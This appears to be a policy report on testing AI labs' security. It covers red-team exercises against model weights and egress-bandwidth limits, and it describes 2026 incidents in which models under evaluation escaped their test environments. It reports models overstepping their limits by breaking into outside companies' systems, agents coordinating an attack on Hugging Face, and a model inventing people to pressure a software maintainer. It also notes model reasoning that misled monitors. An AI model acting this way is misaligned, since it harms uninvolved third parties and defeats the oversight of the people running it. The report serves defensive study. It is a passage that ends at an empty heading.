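Given how seriously RAND's experts took insiders, a lab should start at least one scenario from inside. For the others, it can agree on a date by which the control team will help the testers if they are stuck. The financial schemes call this help a "leg-up", and it might be a login or a network diagram. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the test plan to include deadlines for providing it. It should be something a skilled attacker could have found with more time. The control team may not hand over the flag or switch off a security control, and it must record all the help it gives.

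### Permission from people who own the systems

A lab can't authorise an attack on computers it doesn't own. The Bank of England warns that testers need permission for every system in scope, or they may break the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking. A lab that rents its clusters therefore needs a written agreement with the cloud provider that specifies which machines the testers may touch, on which dates, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Other customers' systems have to be off limits.

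Asking a provider for permission could alert its security staff, who are among the people being tested. The usual solution is to add one or two of the provider's employees to the control team and hold them to the same secrecy. If a provider refuses to take part, the lab can test only its own side of the connection and should record that gap in the final report. The ECB advises firms to include the right to test in future contracts, and a lab has the most leverage to get this right just before it signs a very large contract.

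Several labs may also depend on the same cloud provider. DORA lets financial firms with a common supplier pool their tests, provided at least one scenario covers the supplier's systems. If labs did the same, the provider would not have to undergo a separate test for each lab, but competitors would have to plan an exercise together and decide who sees the results. The ECB advises keeping the number of parties small, since each one needs its own risk assessment and has to agree to changes.

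The contract also limits the testers. They have to protect information at least as strictly as the firm does, destroy what they collect and report any breach of their own. They may not destroy equipment or threaten, bribe or blackmail employees. They may enter a building or deceive staff only with the firm's formal consent and within the law. A state attacker has no such limits. Because testers can't offer bribes, an exercise can't show whether a particular engineer would accept one, but it can show what access a briber would gain through that engineer's account.

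### Protecting a live training run

All three schemes require testing on live systems, though CBEST allows exceptions for legal or ethical reasons. A replica is safer, but people build replicas from what they believe the real system looks like, so they tend to leave out the old accounts, temporary exceptions and forgotten connections that an attacker would look for.

A lab has more reason than a bank to test on a replica, because testers could crash a costly training run or alter it without anyone noticing. One sensible compromise is to attack the live login systems, storage, networks and offices, test anything that alters training on a dummy job, and try anything that might crash the cluster only on a replica.

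Before the attack starts, engineers should check that they can restore the systems from backups. They should also save the state of every live run, in a place the testers can't reach. The control team then needs to agree on the events that will stop the test. For a training cluster they might include these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Testers find they can read the real weights | They record the proof and go no further, without opening or copying the files |
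| A live run slows down, produces errors or starts learning less well than expected | All testing pauses until the training engineers have ruled out the test as the cause |
| A tester's change reaches a real job | Testing stops, and engineers return the run to a saved state from before the change |
| Testers enter a system that belongs to someone else | They withdraw, and the control team tells the owner |
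| Anyone finds signs of a real intruder | Testing stops, and the incident team takes over with the testers' full logs |

Any member of the control team should be able to stop the test without the others' agreement. The testers' tools should also stop working outside the agreed systems and dates, in case somebody forgets to turn them off.

### The attack

Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks under TIBER-EU and DORA, so that the testers have time to get in, move through the network, reach the flags and leave. They record the time of everything they do, which is needed to work out how long the defenders took to notice. They report to the control team at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily contact, especially at critical moments. They treat the plan as a guide and look for another route if one is closed, as a real attacker would.

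The defenders may catch the testers in the third week, with nine weeks of testing left. The control team can try to keep the exercise going without revealing it, for example by letting the defenders shut out the testers and then starting another scenario. It shouldn't step in too early, since the defenders' response is part of the test. If there is no other way to continue, testers and defenders can work together openly, and that time counts towards the 12 weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Best Practices* (2025) reserves this for exceptional circumstances and requires the test manager's approval beforehand.

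Testers sometimes find a weakness too serious to leave open until the exercise ends. The control team may then have it repaired during the test, even though the repair may close off a promising route and make the defenders suspicious. If a real attacker could immediately use the weakness to reach the weights, the lab should fix it and accept the disruption to the exercise.

### What an outbound limit buys

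The time to detect, one result of the exercise, is much more useful alongside the speed at which data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If a model's weights consist of 1 trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up 2 bytes, the weights total 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time a thief needs to copy them.

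| Speed of outgoing traffic | Time to copy 2 TB | Share copied after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | All |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 16% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 1.6% |

Suppose the defenders need 72 hours to notice the copying and can stop it at once. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief finished almost three days earlier. At 10 megabits per second, the thief has copied about a sixth of the weights. The thief probably can't run the model from that fraction, but the loss is still serious because someone might come back for the rest. At the break-even speed, about 62 megabits per second, a full copy takes 72 hours. A lab that could halve its detection time would be equally safe at twice the speed.

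Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits make them slow to copy, which gives defenders more time to detect a theft. Anthropic listed the limits among its protections against attackers without state backing, along with rules that require two people to approve access to the weights. According to a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

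This defence is attractive because it doesn't depend on keeping every intruder out. But the calculation assumes that the thief copies the file uncompressed, over one connection that the lab monitors. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter loses some quality but shrinks the file to 0.5 terabytes. At 10 megabits per second, the thief can then copy about 65 per cent of it in 72 hours and all of it in 4.6 days. A second route of the same speed cuts the total time to about 56 hours. A lab therefore has to limit the total that can leave by all routes, including any that its engineers have forgotten.

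The limit doesn't help if someone physically steals the drives. It also does little to protect research secrets, because at 10 megabits per second an intruder can copy out a megabyte of code in less than a second. A lab also has legitimate reasons to move its weights quickly, for instance to the data centres that serve customers, so somebody must be able to grant exceptions. An exercise should test whether an intruder could obtain one.

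The marker file is too small to test any of this, so the lab can store a 2-terabyte file of random data beside the weights, under the same monitoring, and have the testers try to send it to a server the lab controls. The lab should measure the time from when the first byte leaves to when the traffic stops, because a transfer can continue after someone notices it. Random data hardly compresses, so this tests only the defence against theft of an uncompressed copy.

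### Replay and repair

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about the exercise. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then compare that report with their own logs and write their own. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides go through the attack together, step by step, and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also hold a joint exercise, in which they may try things the testers didn't get to.

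The lab can often learn more by comparing the testers' log with the defenders' log than by reading either one alone. Suppose the testers' log shows that they started sending out the large file on a Friday evening. The defenders' log shows that an alarm went off within a minute, but nobody read it until Monday evening. Detection took 72 hours, and a more sensitive alarm wouldn't have shortened that. The lab needs someone on duty at weekends with the authority to cut the connection.

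The testers then remove their tools, and the lab changes any passwords they obtained. The ECB suggests waiting until after the replay to do this, if possible, so that the evidence is still there. It also warns that backups made during the test may contain the testers' tools. A lab that restores a cluster from one of these backups a year later could restore the testers' access too.

For each weakness, the repair plan lists the root cause, the fix, the person responsible, the deadline and the risk of doing nothing. People are most tempted to skip the root cause. If the testers got in through a former contractor's account, the lab can close the account in a minute, but it still has to find out why nobody closed it when the contractor left.

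A TIBER-EU test formally ends when the authority approves the summary and the repair plan and issues an attestation. The firm may not have made the repairs by then, although its supervisors can follow them up. A lab should add a retest. The cheapest kind repeats the route that worked before and shows whether the lab closed that particular gap. AI agents may be well suited to it. Giving new testers the same objective and letting them find their own route costs more but better tests whether the lab fixed the cause.

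### The report to the board

The board approved the scope, so the people who carried out the test should report the results to it directly. TIBER-EU's summary report covers which flags the testers reached and missed, what help they received, what the defenders detected and why attacks succeeded. Most of this could fit on two pages for a lab's directors, who need to know whether the testers reached the marker file, how much help they had, how long the defenders took to notice and stop them, and which weaknesses are still open.

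The full report would be valuable to an attacker because it describes a working route to the model weights. The lab should print few copies, if any, and leave machine names and network addresses out of the board's version, but that version should still include the bad news. If the security team writes the summary alone, "testers reached the marker file after receiving a login" can easily become "testers required assistance", so the directors should also see a version that the testers have signed.

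Some repairs will be expensive or slow down research, and the managers who run training may prefer to leave the weakness unfixed. The repair plan has to state what could happen if they do. If an intruder could copy the weights over a weekend, only the directors should accept that risk, and they should do so by name and set a date to review it.

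## How to judge whether the testing was adequate

If testers fail to reach a lab's weights, the lab may be well defended or the test may have been poor. The director, auditor or regulator who receives the testers' report can't repeat the attack and may not follow all the technical detail. But they can check how the lab set up the test, and they can do much of that with ordinary documents.

### What to ask for

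| Criterion | Evidence that should satisfy a reader | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of every system and supplier that could lead to the target, with a reason for each exclusion | Office software, contractors or the cloud provider are missing without explanation |
| Realism | The date each person learned of the test, and a record of all help the testers received | The defenders were on alert, or the test used a replica and nobody listed how it differs from the real system |
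| Independence | The testers' contract, their other business with the lab, and a summary they signed | Managers edited the findings, or the testers also sold the lab its defences |
| Time and access | The days each tester worked, and the accounts, designs and code they could use | Only a start date and an end date |
| Frequency | The date of the test and a list of major changes since | The lab has since opened a new cluster or changed a major supplier |
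| Time to detect | The times of the testers' first action, the first alarm, the first human response and the cut-off | A single average that leaves out whatever the defenders never noticed |
| Repair | A retest by someone who did not make the repair | The only evidence is a statement that the problem is fixed |
| Readership | A list of the people who hold the full report, including at least one director | Nobody outside the security team has it, or someone sent it round by ordinary email |

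The test's scope deserves the most attention, because a lab can pass a demanding test by leaving out its weakest systems. A director can check the scope by asking the finance department which companies the lab pays for software and services, then comparing that list with the suppliers in the test report. Any supplier missing from the report needs an explanation.

Software unrelated to training can still expose a lab, and so can employees' own equipment. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that a misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public in late March 2026. The next month, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a Bloomberg News report that outsiders had gained access to its model Mythos, partly through a contractor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). RAND cites a breach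 at LastPass, a password-storage company, that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Testers' failure to break into a system is much stronger evidence of the lab's security if they had its source code. Directors may suspect that giving testers the lab's designs and source code makes their job too easy, but RAND advises labs at SL3 to assume that some attackers have spent more time studying a system than its developers have.

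An average detection time can mislead because it covers only the actions that defenders detected. Suppose the testers took 20 actions that should have set off an alarm, and the defenders noticed 12 of them, after an average of 40 minutes. A report that gave only the 40-minute average would leave out the more important result, which is that the defenders missed the other eight.

Testers who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient. If the lab used its own staff or a firm it hires regularly, an outsider should read the original logs as well as the summary. The outside auditor envisaged in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 might be able to do this. Testers can also have a reason to exaggerate, for example if they sell a product that would fix what they found.

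Labs and suppliers sometimes take a long time to install fixes, or install them on some machines and forget others. RAND gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that criminals used between 2015 and 2018, which relied on flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. Repeating the original attack and seeing it fail is therefore much stronger evidence that a flaw has been fixed than a list of repairs marked "complete".

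Some of these criteria matter more than others. Nothing else in the report can make up for failing to test a system. An outsider who reads the logs can partly make up for testers who weren't independent, and the lab can easily correct a careless distribution list.

### What RAND and the EU Code require

RAND's security levels include testing as well as protection, and the tests become harder at each level.

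| Level | Main testing and review that RAND lists |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Mandatory external reviews; a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration tests, including of buildings; a well-funded, elite outside red team with access to designs and code, which also tests insider threats; frequent searches for intruders already inside |
| SL4 | Automated and manual attempts to copy out the weights; continuing research into attacks on the systems that give access to them; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
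| SL5 | An active search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported |

An annual outside review is enough testing to support a claim of SL2, but not SL3. Any report to the board should cover the search for intruders already inside separately, because a red-team exercise shows whether someone could get in now but may not reveal someone who got in last year.

RAND's overview is more specific about who should test, and with what access, than about results. It doesn't set a minimum number of weeks, a maximum time to detect or a deadline for retests. The financial schemes are more precise on several of these points. They specify 12 weeks of active testing and set rules on testers' experience. A lab could reasonably follow TIBER-EU on the length and management of a test, and RAND on the testers' skills and access.

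The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves more to the company. Its security appendix includes outside security reviews and red-teaming among the ways for signatories to check that their protections work, but lets them use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The required rigor of the tests depends on the company's Security Goal, so an auditor should read the goal before the test report. If the goal covers criminals and insiders but no foreign states, a test that imitates a criminal gang may satisfy the Code but leave the board knowing very little about the company's protection against its most dangerous opponents.

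### What a clean result shows

Suppose that each exercise has the same probability p of reaching the weights, and that the exercises are independent of each other. The chance that n exercises all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long run of failures would be unlikely. The usual way to set a limit is to find the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

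This is the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence. So few failures would be unlikely if p were higher, but they are consistent with any lower value.

| Exercises in a row that failed to reach the weights | How high p could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One clean exercise rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, a lab would need 59 clean exercises in a row, which would take about 175 years at one every three years.

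These percentages are worst cases rather than estimates. After three clean exercises, a lab may have excellent reasons to believe that its true p is far below 63 per cent, but those reasons have to come from what it knows about its defences, because three results are too few to show that p is so low.

Real exercises also violate the assumption of independence. A lab tends to rehire the same firm, which uses methods it already knows, and to copy the scope from the previous contract. If all ten exercises left out a supplier, ten clean results provide no information about whether an attack through that supplier would succeed. In the extreme case, every exercise repeats the first in all the ways that matter, so ten provide no more evidence than one and the limit stays at 95 per cent. Using different testers, starting points and objectives makes the results more nearly independent.

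p also changes over time. Repairs lower it, and new clusters, employees and software may raise it. A newly discovered flaw in a program that the lab has used for years can also raise it. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any one time. Even good testers can't try a flaw they don't know about.

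Even if a lab knew p exactly, it would know only the testers' chance of success, and a state can spend far more time on an attack. Five testers working for 12 weeks put in 300 working days. RAND's fourth class of attacker can assign 100 people for a year, or roughly 23,000 working days. If a state's hackers were no better than the testers but kept trying for two years, they would have time for between eight and nine 12-week attempts. If p were 26 per cent, the highest value that ten clean exercises allow, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. It could overstate the attackers' chances, because they may keep running into the same obstacle, or understate them, because attackers learn as they go.

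States can also use methods that take too long to imitate in a 12-week test. RAND notes that states may train people and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before choosing a particular target. It also mentions Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

A reader can learn more from how the testers failed to steal the weights than from the fact that they failed. If testers at one lab gave up without obtaining a single login, and testers at another reached the storage server but lacked one permission, both labs could truthfully report that the weights were safe, though the second was much closer to losing them. The most useful part of the report may be the testers' list of what they would have tried next.

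A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it proves that at least one route existed. The director then has to ask how much help the testers had and whether a real attacker could have got the same help.

### Certificates and bug bounties

Labs often answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both involve outside auditors and provide real evidence, mostly about how consistently a company manages its security.

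In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is much more useful.

A director reading a SOC 2 report should start with the description of the system under audit, which the company writes. That description may omit the training clusters. The report may also exclude controls at the company's suppliers, which auditors call the carve-out method. This is legitimate, and the report must disclose it, but someone who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a website won't know about it.

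ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep reviewing the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. It covers only the scope printed on it, which could be one office or one product. A second document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the company has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out.

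Neither scheme requires a full red-team exercise. An auditor can confirm that a lab reviews its alarms every day without finding out whether a skilled intruder would set one off. A lab with neither document may well have disorganised security, so their absence is worth asking about. At its higher levels, RAND includes formal standards in addition to simulated attacks, such as the US government's NIST SP 800-171 at SL3 and FedRAMP High at SL4.

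Participants in bug bounties really do attack the systems, but outsiders can't easily tell how hard they tried. A year with few reports might mean that the lab is secure, or that the rewards are too small to interest good researchers. The lab should therefore report how many people took part, which systems they were allowed to test, what it paid and how long fixes took.

Bounty rules also commonly require researchers to stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. This protects customers' data, but the lab learns only about the first step of an attack and has to guess at the rest. A red team with permission to continue could find out whether the same flaw lets an attacker reach the model weights.

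### The Cathedral case

Anthropic's bounty led to a much larger finding in early October 2026, when Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems. The Washington Post made the story public on 26 October by reporting on a draft of Cathedral's findings, and other outlets' accounts rely heavily on that article.

Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They used flaws in business software that many other companies also run. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral notified the software's makers, withheld their names for security reasons and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

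The systems held business contact details for some of Anthropic's customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral could not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the weights, according to Anthropic's statements in Yildirim (2026), *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and said Cathedral had overstated the consequences for national security. The 12 hours also exclude the days the researchers had earlier spent working unsuccessfully on Anthropic's own software. Even with those days included, the attempt took far less time than a standard red-team exercise.

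If Cathedral did hide part of its activity, the complaint about the rules is serious, because Anthropic would have had to find out for itself what else Cathedral had accessed. The flaws would still be real. Both companies may be partly right about the consequences, since a few sales and personnel systems are a small part of a lab, but staff records and Slack messages are useful to a spy.

Cathedral had a lot to gain from a dramatic story. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company sells AI-driven security tools with a focus on military uses, that investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding, and that at least three federal agencies are clients. Yildirim notes that co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's public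 dispute with Anthropic. But Anthropic had a reason to play the incident down. *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* (Independent en Español) reports that the news broke only hours after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic still admitted that outsiders got into several of its internal systems and that its monitoring had flagged only some of what they did, so these are the safest facts to rely on.

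Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI start-up Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said connections between outside applications and company systems remain an acute problem across the industry, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to Inc. Russia. Independent en Español reported that several researchers saw a basic failure in third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. A basic failure is still a concern for a lab because less capable attackers can exploit it too.

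Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". That is true only of what the vendor can access. A lab can still keep its model weights where its sales software can't access them, and as far as anyone has reported, Anthropic did.

Measured against the criteria for a planned test, the case looks like this:

| Criterion | The Cathedral case |
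|---|---|
| Scope | Covered suppliers and office software, which many tests might omit. It is unclear whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights |
| Realism | High. Cathedral chose its own route, though it says it limited how much data it accessed |
| Independence | Anthropic did not direct the work, but Cathedral profits from alarming results |
| Time and access | Several days of failed attempts, then less than 12 hours of work by AI agents; no reported help from inside |
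| Frequency | A single event, on no schedule |
| Time to detect | Unknown. Anthropic noticed some activity before Cathedral's report and cut off access "the same day" |
| Repair | Anthropic reconnected the services after the suppliers confirmed their fixes; no independent retest has become public |
| Readership | The draft circulated in the US government and reached a newspaper, though without the names of the software |

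The case is strong evidence about the security of Anthropic's suppliers and very weak evidence about the security of its weights. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it may never have tried. If a red team had spent 12 weeks trying to copy a marker file and failed, Anthropic would have learned something about its inner defences.

Anthropic's statement also leaves out the time to detect, the number a director would most want. Calculating it requires knowing when the agents first got in and when the first alarm went off. The statement gives only "the same day", and it isn't clear whether this means the day of the alarm or the day of Cathedral's report. The monitoring worked well if the alarm went off within an hour and someone acted on it, but not if the agents had already been inside for days.

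Taking the services offline until the suppliers confirmed the fixes was sensible, but the suppliers were vouching for their own repairs. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing, told TechRadar that the real measure is "independent verification that those attack paths are closed". His company would benefit if more labs took that advice, but the advice is good. Anthropic's directors could ask a different team to retry the same routes and then look for new ones through the same suppliers. They should also find out whether the company's last red-team exercise covered this software and, if it didn't, who decided to leave it out.

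## Testing the environments in which models are evaluated

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in a contractor's environment. OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases that summer and autumn. In each case, a model being tested gained unauthorised access to computers unrelated to the test.

An evaluation environment has to keep the model being tested from getting out, whereas a red-team exercise on training infrastructure mostly shows whether an attacker can get to the weights. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that a capable model is a threat even in an environment with no sensitive data. Such an environment can look low-risk because it may contain only invented companies and secrets.

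Labs run cybersecurity evaluations to find out the most a model can do, so they switch off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in the public product and tell the model to break into a system. They repeat these tests many thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour will eventually appear. Contractors often build the test environments, and the lab's own staff may not know exactly how each one is set up.

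### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious known case took place in OpenAI's own environment, during the ExploitGym evaluation. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. "Agents" are models that carry out long tasks using software tools.

| Date in 2026 | What happened and who noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others without permission, and agents using the internet when they shouldn't |
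| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's live systems |
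| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion that it has detected and contained |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's internal systems starts a new investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation from running at all |
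| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in an evaluation environment can therefore gain access to the lab's own systems as well as outside ones. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

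When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose model had attacked it, but it had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines, and other possible victims would benefit from having one ready.

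When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but it left out the warnings in May and June. The alert came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting by staff. It concerned activity inside OpenAI, and nothing in the company's account suggests that its monitoring had detected the attack on Hugging Face itself.

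Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on 29 July, and OpenAI staff spoke about the case at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page technical report. The same day, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July.

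Only three outside investigators examined the case, and they spent just six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had good access during that time, including to about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning. But the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue fell outside the dates of their investigation, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the most important management failure in the case.

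### Anthropic's review of its logs

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and halted all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three cases among 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. On 27 July it notified the contractor and two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It had still not reached the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

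In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with the contractor.

By this account, the earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2026) that he welcomed the review and quick disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

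The first search also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, covering far more than cybersecurity tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four cases and no others as bad or worse. Anthropic disclosed the fourth case and the wider scan's results on 9 September.

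### One contractor, several labs

Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several labs, built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's cases happened, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular said the cause was the same problem Anthropic had described a week earlier.

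Google's case took longer to become public. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again in tests run by Irregular, and that Google confirmed this on 18 September after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. If no organisation was counted twice, models in Irregular's tests entered the systems of eight organisations in total.

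Ofonagoro also listed OpenAI among the labs with incidents at this contractor. But OpenAI has said that its incidents involving Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face case, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

A lab might reasonably hire a specialist because the specialist works for the other labs too and knows what good tests look like. But one mistake by a shared specialist can affect several labs at once.

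### Faulty environment or faulty model?

On 30 July Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because the company had told them they were offline. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

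Anthropic withdrew much of this on 9 September. Its first analysis had relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further experiments suggested those statements were unreliable. When researchers replayed parts of the run by Mythos 5, its most powerful model at the time, with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model that had originally stopped by itself kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, though it still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four cases.

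A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is better evidence that model behaviour matters, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and nobody had misconfigured anything. In July the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. The attempt failed. In later experiments the model persisted even after the institute told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, the attack followed 83 per cent of the time with Mythos 5 and 0 to 13 per cent with three other models.

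OpenAI regards its incident as a failure of alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It had tested its environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Some security specialists still see little new in this. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar remedies of isolating whatever runs code and limiting what stolen credentials can do.

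If the environment was the main problem, a lab can test each configuration thoroughly and then rely on it for any model. If the model's behaviour matters as much, the lab has to repeat the test for each new model, because a more capable or more reckless model may get past a barrier that contained its predecessor. In that case, the lab also has to find out what a model does when the barrier fails.

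The isolation test should come first, because it requires few resources and would have prevented Anthropic's cases. Better model behaviour can't replace it yet. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real conduct, but a failure rate of about 30 per cent is too high for a security control.

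### A checklist for evaluation environments

The cases suggest five checks, which a director or regulator could also ask a lab to demonstrate.

1. Confirm isolation before every run. Each machine in the environment can try to contact a server the lab owns, and the run should not start if any of them succeeds. Before a new series of tests, a red team should start with the access an agent would have and try to reach the same server by any route, including through the services that supply the environment with software. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. It also asks them to check that every task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. A model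 also needs a way to give up. In the January case, Claude had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the environment didn't let it.

2. Put responsibilities in writing. A contract should state who closes the internet connection, who checks it, who watches the run and who calls the victim if something goes wrong. It should also oblige the contractor to warn its other customers as soon as one of them finds a fault. The prompt needs similar care. Anthropic asks partners to list the permitted targets and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still holds if someone has left the connection open.

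3. Monitor runs live. Anthropic's seven intrusive runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, long enough for someone to step in. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. Such monitors have a weakness of their own. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. A lab should therefore watch network connections too, since a model can't talk its way out of a record of those.

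4. Give someone the authority to stop. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and still let them continue. Responders who receive one of OpenAI's most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they must pause the activity. Had the staff treated the June alert that way, the evaluation would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Restarting needs an owner as well. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and the people handling that incident did not grasp the importance of what another team had seen in May.

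5. Review old logs regularly, and keep them long enough to do so. Before July Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The three cases it found first involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random tenth of the logs would have had a 47 per cent chance of including any of the six, and about a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing all three cases. An automated search of everything is much better, but the missed transcripts show that someone has to check that "everything" really is complete.

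### What the labs changed

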